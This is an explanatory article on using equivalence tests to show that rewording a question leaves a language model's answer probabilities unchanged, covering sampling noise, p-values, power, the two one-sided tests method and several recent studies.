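# Equivalence testing for showing that rewording a question leaves a language model's answers unchanged

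## Answers as probabilities, and rewording as a possible shift in them

Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that two quantities are the same to within a stated tolerance. Drug regulators use it to judge whether a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream in the same amounts as the original. A newer use is in the study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers want to know whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded with the intention of keeping its meaning. Comparing one answer to each wording is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the identical question.

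### The answer as a random draw

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes temperature 0 as always taking the highest-scoring next word.

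A model might answer yes 70 percent of the time when asked "Should cities charge drivers a fee to enter the centre?" That 70 percent is its answer probability, the chance that it gives a particular answer to one wording under fixed settings. The settings include the model version, the temperature, any instructions that come before the question, and how much reasoning the model does before it replies. Changing any of these may change the probability even if the wording stays the same.

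The reworded question "Should drivers have to pay a fee to enter the centre of a city?" has its own answer probability. The shift is p₁ − p₂, in percentage points, where p₁ is the answer probability of the original and p₂ is that of the rewording. If the model answers yes 70 percent of the time under the original and 62 percent under the rewording, the shift is 8 points.

Two answers can differ even when the shift is zero. If both wordings have an answer probability of 70 percent, single replies to each will disagree 42 percent of the time by chance. One reply per wording therefore gives very little information about the shift.

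A researcher can sometimes read an answer's probability directly from the model's output. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends this when the provider exposes next-token probabilities and the model answers in its first token. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and then the only way to estimate the probability is to ask the question many times, in a fresh conversation each time, and count how often each answer appears.

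Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, unless temperature 0 is what one wants to study. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 each of those chances rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This rounding would also distort the effect of rewording. A shift from 51 percent yes to 49 percent would look like a complete reversal, while a shift from 95 percent to 55 percent would not show at all. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, put 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models under deterministic settings. Such results show a model's most likely answer but not how likely it was.

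Temperature 0 does not remove all the randomness either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. The completions differed because of how servers process requests in batches, and all 1,000 were identical once software removed the dependence on batching. Randomness also affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), their success rates vary so much between identical runs that a 3-point gain on a single run could be chance.

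### How far chance can separate two identical wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a model the road-charge question 20 times, then asks it another 20 times with identical wording, and the probability of a yes is 70 percent each time. The first batch might contain 16 yeses (80 percent) and the second 12 (60 percent). If the second batch had used a reworded question, this 20-point gap would have looked like a strong effect of phrasing.

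Such a gap is fairly common. With 20 draws in each batch and a true answer probability of 70 percent, the two counts differ by at least four in slightly under a quarter of cases and match exactly in only about one in seven.

The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured proportion and the true one. For a proportion p measured from n independent draws it is

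√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the standard error is √(0.21/20), or about 10 percentage points. A measured shift contains the noise of two proportions, so its standard error is larger. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 14.5 points for two batches of 20. The table gives the figures for larger batches, still with an answer probability of 70 percent.

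| Draws per wording | Standard error of each proportion | Standard error of the measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

The noise shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The noise is largest when the answer probability is 50 percent and shrinks as that probability nears 0 or 100 percent.

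The standard error formula can understate uncertainty when the measured proportion is near 0 or 1. The true p is unknown, so researchers put the measured proportion into the formula, and a model that answers yes 20 times out of 20 gets a standard error of exactly zero. But a model with a true 90 percent chance of answering yes would still give 20 yeses in a row about one time in eight.

It is sensible to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same before attributing changes to rewording. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories, and ran the original prompt three times before comparing it with three paraphrases. Seven of the models chose the same category in all three identical runs for 88 to 98 percent of articles,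 but the eighth, Olmo-3-7B, did so for only 34 percent. Its answers to the paraphrases matched its answers to the original on just 20 to 35 percent of articles. Without the repeated runs, a reader would have attributed all of that disagreement to rewording, when some of the instability was already present with the original prompt.

### What a statistical test reports

Suppose the researcher collects 100 answers to each wording and gets 74 yeses to the original and 66 to the rewording. The measured shift is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.5 points.

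The conventional next step is a difference test. It begins from a null hypothesis, a starting assumption that the data may or may not give grounds to reject. In a difference test the null hypothesis is that the two answer probabilities are exactly equal. If that were so, chance would still produce a gap of 8 points or more, in one direction or the other, in about 22 percent of studies like this one. That figure, 0.22, is the p-value. (The p in its name has no connection with p₁ and p₂.)

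The significance level is the cut-off, usually 0.05, that the researcher compares the p-value with. If the p-value is at or below the cut-off, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant. Here the p-value is 0.22, so the difference is not significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the researcher must fix the cut-off when designing the study, whereas the p-value is known only once the data are in.

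A p-value is most often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It cannot be that probability, because its calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.22 does not mean there is a 22 percent chance that the two wordings give the same answer probabilities, and a large p-value does not show that the shift is zero.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, that the model stayed the same throughout, and that nobody chose which result to publish after seeing the p-values. These assumptions can fail in practice. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the official version and a paraphrased version of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. In English, the economic scores of four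 models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points. But the answers to the two versions came from separate sessions, so the authors do not attribute the shift to wording alone.

A difference test can also miss a real shift. Its power is the chance that it gives a significant result when the answer probabilities really do differ. If the true probabilities are 75 and 65 percent, a difference test at the 0.05 level detects that 10-point shift only about a third of the time with 100 draws per wording, and about 87 percent of the time with 400. Because power depends on the size of the shift and the number of draws, researchers calculate it before a study to decide how many answers to collect. The power of an equivalence test is the chance that it confirms sameness when the wordings really are alike.

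A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of significant or not. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the road-charge data, the estimated shift is 8 points, plus or minus about 12.7, so the interval runs from roughly −5 to +21. Values inside this range fit the data reasonably well, including no shift and a shift of 20 points. With 1,600 draws per wording, the interval would extend only about 3 points to either side.

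The "95 percent" describes the method, not the particular range. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in sound studies, 95 percent of them would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies of how people read these numbers and found that people with advanced statistical training get this wrong too.

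### Why show that a shift is absent

Most statistical testing goes looking for differences, such as a drug that beats a placebo. Some claims about language models run the other way.

The claim that a model holds a stable view depends on its answers staying the same when questions are reworded. If a model endorses road charging under one phrasing and opposes it under another that asks the same thing, either answer by itself reflects the phrasing as much as the model. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two worldview surveys from human psychology and concluded that the models describe the world as less good and less safe than people do. That conclusion would be unreliable if a light edit of the questionnaire could reverse it. Stability matters more when the answer decides whether a system passes a safety check. Huang (2026),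 in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that evaluators commonly record one yes or no and read it as the model's judgment. A model with a settled judgment in favor of something would answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", but models often fail to answer that way.

The other is the claim that an evaluation result does not depend on how the evaluators worded the prompt. A benchmark is of little use if it predicts behaviour only for its own exact phrasing. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) treat this as a requirement for their tests of how willing models are to gamble. They borrow a distinction from psychological testing between test-retest reliability, which is whether the same form gives the same result twice, and parallel-forms reliability, which is whether two versions of a form agree. So they present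 each choice 50 times at temperature 1 and measure the spread between identical prompts separately from the spread between altered ones.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether rewording a question changes a model's answers. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked more than 100 models about 20 everyday choices, such as a name for a cat, in three neutral wordings. The average rate of yes answers was 48 percent for one wording, 31 percent for another and 71 percent for the third. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded one gamble, worth 10 game tokens on average, in 37 ways and found little change in three of the four leading models they tested. For each of those three, the sure payment that the model valued as highly as the gamble varied by less than 0.01 tokens, after excluding the fifth of the rewordings that deviated most.

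The two results may not conflict. "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Should I go with Luna?" are close in meaning, but a person could sensibly answer no to the first and yes to the second, since a name can be good enough without being better. Some of the shift Parikh measured may be a fair response to a slightly different question. Researchers try to guard against this by checking that their rewordings keep the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used one model to rewrite 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models both accepted as equivalent in meaning.

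Average accuracy can also change little while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing typically changed a model's overall accuracy by 5 points or less, while the answers to up to 23 percent of questions switched between right and wrong.

Even a small shift in a model's answer probabilities is a change. To justify saying that rewording leaves the answers unchanged, a researcher has to choose how large a shift is small enough to ignore, then collect enough answers to show that the true shift is within that tolerance.

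## Why failing to find a difference does not show sameness

A difference test can miss a large shift when the sample is small, yet researchers sometimes report a non-significant result as evidence that a rewording changes nothing. Suppose a model answers yes to the road-charge question 14 times out of 20, and yes to a rewording 10 times out of 20. The p-value is about 0.20, so the difference is not significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in the yes rate runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change and also with a drop of 40 points.

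### The missing premise

The reasoning behind the claim of robustness goes like this:

1. If the two wordings have the same answer probability, a difference test will probably give a non-significant result.
2. The test gave a non-significant result.
3. So the two wordings probably have the same answer probability.

A difference test at the 0.05 level gives a non-significant result 95 percent of the time when rewording doesn't shift the answers. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the shift is zero, because it may be almost as likely when the answers do differ and the test isn't sensitive enough to detect it.

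Concluding from a non-significant result that two wordings get the same answers assumes that the test would probably have detected a shift large enough to matter. This assumption about the test's power is often false. With 50 answers per wording and true answer probabilities of 70 and 60 percent, a difference test detects the shift only about 18 percent of the time. A non-significant result therefore occurs 95 percent of the time when the shift is zero and 82 percent of the time when it is 10 points. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after a non-significant result, think there is a 54 percent chance that the shift is zero.

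*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes this mistake in medicine, where researchers called a trial "negative" if it found no significant difference between treatments. One such trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection procedure, for bleeding from swollen veins. The reported sample size calculation called for 1,800 patients, but the trial had 100. If one treatment had been better by the amount considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of a significant result. A test at the 0.05 level has the same chance when there is no difference at all, so the result gave essentially no information about whether the treatments differed by that amount. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to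 20 percentage points.

Many non-significant results together do not show sameness either. Altman and Bland give the example of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant effect, but the pooled data showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. The non-significant results delayed recognition of the drugs' value. Someone who tries 24 rewordings with 20 answers each and gets 19 non-significant results could also be missing a real difference.

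Language model researchers can make the same mistake. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the effects that papers claim. It also reanalyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is a good reason not to trust the ranking, but it does not show that the neighbours perform equally well.

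### Reading stability into a difference test

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a difference test for free-text answers, which can't be counted as yes or no. The researcher draws a batch of answers to the original prompt and an equal batch to the altered one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which gives a similarity score for any pair of answers. The test compares the similarities within the original batch with the similarities between the two batches. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the answers between the batches many times and counts how often a shuffle produces a difference at least as large as the real one. The starting hypothesis is that both prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers.

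Rauba and colleagues write that a non-significant result indicates no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, and does not imply that the two distributions are identical. But they then treat non-significance as stability. They asked nine models a medical question with and without an instruction to act in some role. None of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, produced a significant change for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and the paper describes large models as "stable on medical roles".

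Their other results give reason to doubt this reading. Two of the small models, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, showed no significant change for any of the eight roles, which included comedian and child. If non-significance meant stability, these two would be the most stable models in the study. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are more variable and less robust, which may well be right. Variable answers make a shift harder to detect, so a model can get a non-significant result because its answers are noisy.

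The result also depended on how the answers were compared. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embedding models. Even with ada-002, using a different distance measure to compare the similarities could make all four significant. The language model's behavior presumably stayed much the same, while the sensitivity of the test changed.

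In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompts, and at 800 and 900 tokens none of the eight roles had a significant effect. Here they say that longer contexts make changes harder to detect, which is the right way to describe a non-significant result. The same description applies to GPT-4 and the medical roles.

Testing many rewordings makes the problem worse. A researcher who runs ten difference tests will often apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This guards against finding differences that don't exist, but it also lowers the power of every test. With 400 answers per wording and true answer probabilities of 75 and 65 percent, power falls from about 87 to about 61 percent. Rauba and colleagues recommend collecting more answers to make up for the loss, but a researcher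 who wants to report stability has no incentive to do so, because the correction makes non-significant results more likely.

### Requiring 80 percent power

The natural way to repair this argument is to report that the difference was not significant and add that the test had at least 80 percent power to detect a shift that would matter. If such a shift existed, the test would probably have given a significant result, and it did not.

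Drug researchers used this method for years to argue that two versions of a medicine reach the bloodstream in equal amounts. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) called it the power approach and showed that it can lead to wrong conclusions.

The power approach requires a non-significant result from a difference test at the 0.05 level and an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect the largest acceptable difference. The power is only an estimate because it depends on the true variability of the measurements, which the researcher has to estimate from the same data.

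In Schuirmann's example, two drugs count as equivalent if their averages differ by less than 20 units. The study has 10 degrees of freedom, about what a trial with 12 subjects provides. At that size, a difference is significant if it exceeds 2.23 standard errors, and the estimated power reaches 80 percent if the standard error is at most 6.44 units. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units.

| | Standard error 6 | Standard error 2 |
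|---|---|---|
| Difference in standard errors | 1.7 | 5 |
| Difference test | Not significant | Significant |
| Estimated power at least 80 percent? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict of the power approach | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −3.4 to 23.4 | 5.5 to 14.5 |

The more precise study fails the power approach even though its interval lies well within the limits of ±20, which is good evidence that the drugs are equivalent by the agreed definition. The less precise study passes even though its interval extends beyond 20. Schuirmann called this illogical. An estimate close enough to zero to pass should still pass when precision improves, but under the power approach it must be ever closer to zero, until in the limit only an observed difference of exactly zero would pass.

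The same thing happens with language models. Suppose a researcher decides that a shift of less than 10 points doesn't matter, collects 400 answers to each wording, and gets 280 yeses to one and 256 to the other. The measured shift is 6 points, with a p-value of about 0.07. Because this difference is not significant and the test had about an 84 percent chance of detecting a 10-point shift, the wordings count as equivalent under the power approach, even though the 95 percent interval reaches 12.5 points. A second researcher collects 10,000 answers to each wording and gets 7,000 and 6,800 yeses. The measured shift is 2 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.3, but the p-value is 0.002, so the wordings do not count as equivalent under the power approach.

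A difference test is unsuited to showing sameness, even with a power condition. The condition ensures that the study is sensitive, but a sensitive difference test will detect shifts far too small to matter. To conclude that the answers are unchanged, the researcher therefore needs a study that meets the power condition but is not sensitive enough to detect small shifts.

The power approach also does not control the chance of the error that matters most, declaring two things equivalent when their difference is at the limit. Schuirmann calculated that this chance depends on the size and precision of the study. Its maximum is 6 percent with 10 degrees of freedom and nearly 10 percent with 40, and it approaches 20 percent as studies grow. In general, then, the chance is neither the 5 percent that some users inferred from the difference test's 0.05 level nor the 20 percent that others inferred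 from the requirement of 80 percent power.

In a very precise study, the chance of this error drops almost to zero, but the chance of recognising real equivalence also falls sharply unless the true difference is close to zero. Schuirmann considered a study so precise that the whole acceptable range was 16 standard errors wide. Two drugs with identical averages passed 95 percent of the time, but two drugs with an acceptable true difference, about 60 percent of the limit, almost never passed.

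### With enough answers, almost any rewording is significant

A small study tends to find no difference whether or not one exists. Difference tests also have the opposite problem, because a large enough study will find a difference even when it is too small to matter.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and a slightly different version of the question. They drew 168,700 answers to each. The model said yes 87.0 percent of the time to one wording and 94.8 percent to the other. The standard error of that 7.8-point difference is about 0.1 points, so the gap is roughly 80 standard errors wide and the p-value is effectively zero.

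The paper isn't entirely clear about what the second wording was. The main text gives it as "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?", which only adds two full stops. In the caption of the figure that reports the result, the question ends with "Was he a great man?" That would be a larger change, since someone could think Fisher was a great statistician but, because he supported eugenics, not a great man. So the 7.8-point gap is solid evidence that the two wordings had different answer probabilities, but it may not measure the effect of punctuation alone.

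A gap of 7.8 points is not obviously trivial, since a researcher who had set a margin of 5 points would count it as a real change. But the test would also have flagged a much smaller gap. With 168,700 answers per wording, a shift from 70 to 70.5 percent would be significant about nine times in ten.

A model computes its answer probabilities from the exact tokens of the prompt, so rewording a question almost always changes those probabilities at least slightly. The exceptions may be questions where the model is so nearly certain that the probabilities are effectively 0 or 100 percent. For the rest, a difference test's starting assumption, that the rewording has no effect, is false before anyone collects data. Whether the test rejects that assumption depends on the size of the shift and the number of answers collected.

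The table shows how often a difference test at the 0.05 level would be nonsignificant when the answer probability under the original wording is 70 percent.

| Answers per wording | True shift 0 | True shift 2 points | True shift 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 84% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 14% | under 1% |
| 100,000 | 95% | under 1% | under 1% |

A model that shifts by 10 points will usually look stable with 50 answers, while one that shifts by only 2 points will almost always look unstable with 100,000. The second row gives roughly the right results for a researcher who considers 2 points harmless and 10 points serious, but only because a sample of 1,000 answers happens to suit those two numbers.

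*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages on three types of puzzle, with 900 matched pairs of items per model. Difference tests gave significant results for four of the 12 models, but the gap was never more than 4.8 points. *NOLLI* had set an equivalence margin of 10 points, and an equivalence test found that each of the 12 models was equally accurate in the two languages to within that margin. The same statistics apply to comparisons between wordings.

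### Why a tolerance in the starting hypothesis doesn't help

If it is too strict to start by assuming that the shift is zero, the researcher could instead start by assuming that it is no larger than some tolerance. Trivial shifts would then no longer count as discoveries, however many answers the researcher collected.

Testing whether the shift exceeds a tolerance is better for detecting meaningful changes, but it doesn't help a researcher show that the answers stayed the same. Sameness is still the starting assumption, and with too little data the test can fail to reject it even when it is false. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, the true probability of a given answer is 70 percent under one wording and 40 percent under the other, and the researcher collects 20 answers per wording. The shift is three times the tolerance, but a test at the 0.05 level would fail to reject the assumption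 that it is within the tolerance about six times in ten.

Acharyya and colleagues propose a test of this type that can be used for yes-or-no questions. Their starting hypothesis is composite, meaning it covers many possible values of the answer probability instead of one. They base the tolerance on the model's behavior on wordings that the researcher considers equivalent, instead of choosing a number themselves.

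1. The researcher writes a family of wordings that should all count as the same question. In the Fisher example these vary his title, the form of his name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician".
2. The starting hypothesis is that the answer probability of a new question lies within the range covered by this family, from a lowest value a to a highest value b.
3. Since a and b are unknown, the researcher runs a small pilot study to estimate them. In the Fisher example this took 20 wordings with 50 answers each.
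4. The researcher fixes a total budget of answers. An algorithm then picks the number of wordings to sample (w), the number of answers to each, and a threshold c. It looks for the combination that gives the most power while holding the chance of a false rejection to the chosen significance level, α.
5. The researcher samples that many wordings from the family, collects the answers to each, and collects the same number of answers to the new question.
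6. The test statistic is the distance between the measured proportion for the new question and the nearest proportion in the family. In symbols it is T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, where p̂′ is the proportion for the new question, p̂ⱼ is the proportion for the family's wording number j, and the minimum runs over all the sampled wordings.
7. If T is greater than c, the researcher rejects the starting hypothesis and concludes that the new question is different. Otherwise the hypothesis stands.

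The number of wordings matters because the new question might belong to the family and still happen to lie far from every wording sampled. Acharyya and colleagues assume that the family's answer probabilities are spread evenly between a and b. If the new question belongs to the family, a randomly sampled wording then has at least a c/(b − a) chance of landing within c of it. The chance that all w wordings miss is at most (1 − c/(b − a))ʷ. To keep this at or below α, the researcher needs

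w ≥ |log α| / |log(1 − c/(b − a))|.

For a family ranging from 40 to 60 percent, a threshold of 2 points and an α of 0.1, the formula gives 22 wordings. It treats the answer probabilities as known, but in practice the researcher has to estimate them. The guarantees then hold only if the number of answers per wording grows faster than the square of the number of wordings.

In one run with a budget of five million answers, the estimated range was 89.8 to 100 percent. The algorithm chose 26 wordings, 192,307 answers to each, and a threshold of 8.5 points. As Acharyya and colleagues wanted, the test rarely flagged the version that only added full stops to Fisher's initials, readily flagged one that replaced "statistician" with "eugenicist", and, with a large enough budget, also flagged the "geneticist" version. The whole experiment used about 20 million answers, cost around $200 and took around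 100 hours on one high-end processor.

Acharyya and colleagues offer this test as a way to stop trivial edits from triggering alarms, not as proof of sameness. It would be poor proof because its tolerance comes from how much the model's answers vary across the family of wordings. The less stable the model is, the wider the tolerance and the easier it is for a new wording to pass. A model whose yes rate ranges from 10 to 90 percent depending on the phrasing would almost never fail. Even in the Fisher example, a question with a yes rate of 82 percent could pass if the sample included a wording near the bottom of the range, although other wordings in the family get a yes almost every time.

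Two studies from 2024 also put a tolerance in the starting hypothesis. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model's behavior had changed after an update. Their starting hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new behavior is at most ε, a tolerance that the auditor sets. The test works like a series of bets against that hypothesis, beginning with a stake of 1. In each round the old and new models respond to the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1, for toxicity for example. A small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds, looks for a pattern that separates the old scores from the new ones. If the network's function is φ and the scores are s and s′, the stake is multiplied by

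(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / exp(ε).

Dividing by exp(ε) keeps the stake from growing on average when the difference is within the tolerance. The auditor raises the alarm if the stake ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05.

The test's chance of a false alarm is at most α, no matter when the auditor stops. Under certain assumptions, it will also eventually detect any change larger than the tolerance if the auditor keeps collecting data, but detection isn't guaranteed after any particular number of prompts. In one experiment with the tolerance at zero, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned models to remove their safety training and ran the test on up to 2,000 prompts. For the altered versions closest to the original, the test raised the alarm in almost 80 percent of runs and missed the change in the rest.

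One use that Richter and colleagues have in mind is a regulator checking that a deployed model still behaves like the version it certified. The regulator wants to conclude that the model hasn't changed if the test finds no difference. But the test limits only how often it wrongly flags an unchanged model, not how often it misses a changed one.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether a circuit, a small part of a model's internal network, can do a task as well as the whole model. The starting hypothesis of what they call an equivalence test is that the circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 percent of all inputs, a range they count as equivalent. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the circuit and the model are not equivalent. A circuit passes if the test does not reject the hypothesis.

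Two circuits that engineers had built into models by hand passed, and four that researchers had discovered in trained models failed. The failures are informative because the data contradicted the starting hypothesis, but the passes are weaker evidence because a circuit can also pass when there are too few inputs to expose its flaws. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the hoped-for result is to retain the starting hypothesis, and that they did not study how often the test retains it wrongly.

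In all of these tests, the significance level limits the chance of declaring a difference that isn't there. A researcher who wants to claim that rewording leaves answers unchanged needs to limit the opposite error, which is declaring sameness when there is a real shift. To do this, the researcher assumes that the shift is at least as large as the margin and claims sameness only after rejecting that assumption based on the data. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST.

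Some recent work on language models uses equivalence tests for this reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses TOST because a non-significant result from a conventional test cannot establish equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies TOST to all 28 pairs among eight models that had performed about equally well, to get positive evidence of equivalence.

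An equivalence test that fails to show equivalence does not prove a difference either. Schuirmann advised saying only that the study has not shown equivalence, since a later study of the same two drugs might show it. For the model that said yes 14 times out of 20 and then 10 times out of 20, the researcher would have to report that 20 answers per wording were too few to tell.

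## What "unchanged" can mean

An equivalence test compares a measure of change with a margin, so the researcher first has to choose the measure. For one question in two wordings, the obvious choice is the shift in the model's answers. In a study with hundreds of questions, the researcher could choose several other measures, and the same data can look stable by one and unstable by another.

### Six quantities

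Suppose a researcher puts four yes-or-no questions to a model, each in an original wording and a rewording, and knows the exact answer probabilities.

| Question | Yes, original | Yes, rewording | Shift | Most common answer | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road charge | 70% | 62% | +8 points | Yes both times | 45.2% |
| Fireworks ban | 52% | 48% | +4 points | Changes | 50.1% |
| Free buses | 95% | 75% | +20 points | Yes both times | 27.5% |
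| Sunday trading | 30% | 62% | −32 points | Changes | 54.8% |

Call the two answer probabilities for question i p₁ᵢ and p₂ᵢ, the number of questions N, and the margin m, which is 10 points in this example. A claim that the answers are unchanged could be about any of these:

- The shift on one question, dᵢ = p₁ᵢ − p₂ᵢ. For the road charge it is 8 points.
- The average signed shift, (1/N) Σ dᵢ. Here it is (8 + 4 + 20 − 32)/4 = 0.
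- The average absolute shift, (1/N) Σ |dᵢ|, which ignores direction. Here it is (8 + 4 + 20 + 32)/4 = 16 points.
- The share of questions whose shift exceeds the margin, which is the number with |dᵢ| > m divided by N. Here it is two out of four, or 50 percent.
- Whether the most common answer changes. For a yes-or-no question, it does if one probability is above 50 percent and the other is below. This happens for the fireworks ban and Sunday trading.
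- The disagreement rate, p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), which is the chance that one answer to each wording will differ. For the road charge it is 0.70 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.452.

The rewording did not change the average yes rate, but the yes rate on half the questions shifted by more than the margin. The size of a question's shift also doesn't determine whether its most common answer changes. The fireworks ban has the smallest shift in the table, but its most common answer changes, while the question on free buses shifts five times as far and its most common answer stays yes.

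### How signed shifts cancel

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, BBQ for reliance on stereotypes and MMLU for general knowledge. They paraphrased the text by changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, or converting it to African American English. For each model and each kind of paraphrase, they ran a paired t-test, a difference test on the average change in correctness from the original to the paraphrase. Each question scores +1 if the answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise.

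On MMLU, only two of these 45 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, though the models still changed their answers. Chataigner and colleagues attribute the high p-values to changes in both directions, and they warn that a non-significant result does not mean a model is insensitive to paraphrasing.

Two BBQ examples from Gemma3-12B, the most accurate of the nine models, show how this happens. In one, two men visit a lawyer, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the question is who was unable to understand the discussion. The passage doesn't say. The model correctly chose "Can't answer" for the original text, but picked the man in the wheelchair when the passage used the passive voice. In the other, the model wrongly guessed that a slim man, rather than an obese one, frequently plays sports, but it answered correctly when "from the Y" became "at the Y". The first rewording lost a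 correct answer and the second gained one, so together they leave accuracy unchanged.

Low statistical power, as well as cancellation, may explain some of the high p-values. On BBQ, which has 58,492 examples, even a drop in Gemma3-12B's accuracy from 82.45 to 81.99 percent under the five kinds of paraphrase combined was significant.

In their paraphrase study, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, had the same accuracy on a benchmark of common misconceptions whether they scored its answer to the original wording or its most common result across all the wordings. But the two results differed on 23 percent of the questions. That figure includes questions where the result changed from a wrong answer to no attempt, which doesn't affect accuracy. Engineers see similar turnover, called churn, when they compress a model and its overall accuracy holds steady.

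The average signed shift is still the right quantity for some claims. If a company publishes only an overall accuracy score, changes that offset each other don't affect the score. But a researcher who claims that a model has a stable opinion on each of 200 questions needs a quantity in which a rise on one question can't cancel a fall on another.

The average absolute shift has that property, but chance inflates it. If both wordings have an answer probability of 70 percent and the researcher collects 20 answers to each, the measured shift averages zero over many repetitions, but its absolute size averages almost 12 points. With 400 answers per wording, the absolute size still averages about 2.6 points. Chance also inflates the share of questions over the margin. In the 20-answer example, the measured shift is 10 points or more in either direction about six times in ten.

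### Disagreement without a shift

A model that says yes 50 percent of the time to both wordings has a shift of zero and a disagreement rate of 50 percent. Rewording has not changed how it answers. If a model says yes to both wordings with probability p, single answers to the two wordings disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time. That is 18 percent when p is 90 percent and about 2 percent when p is 99 percent.

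The disagreement rate can never be smaller than the absolute shift, so a very low rate is good evidence that the shift is small. A high rate says little about the shift until the researcher subtracts the disagreement that the model shows when the prompt stays the same. Two answers to the first wording disagree 2p₁(1 − p₁) of the time, and two answers to the second disagree 2p₂(1 − p₂) of the time. Subtracting the average of these from the rate between the wordings leaves exactly

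(p₁ − p₂)².

For the road charge, answers disagree 45.20 percent of the time between wordings and an average of 44.56 percent of the time within them. The 8-point shift therefore adds only 0.64 points of disagreement. A researcher who looks for extra disagreement between wordings will easily miss a shift of that size.

*JudgeSense* (2026) compares rewordings with identical repeats in this way, for models that judge other text. When 19 judges rated coherence, their agreement score was on average 0.181 lower for reworded instructions than for identical repeats. The loss was closer to zero for judges that often disagreed with themselves on identical prompts, so noise in the answers tends to hide sensitivity to wording in this comparison.

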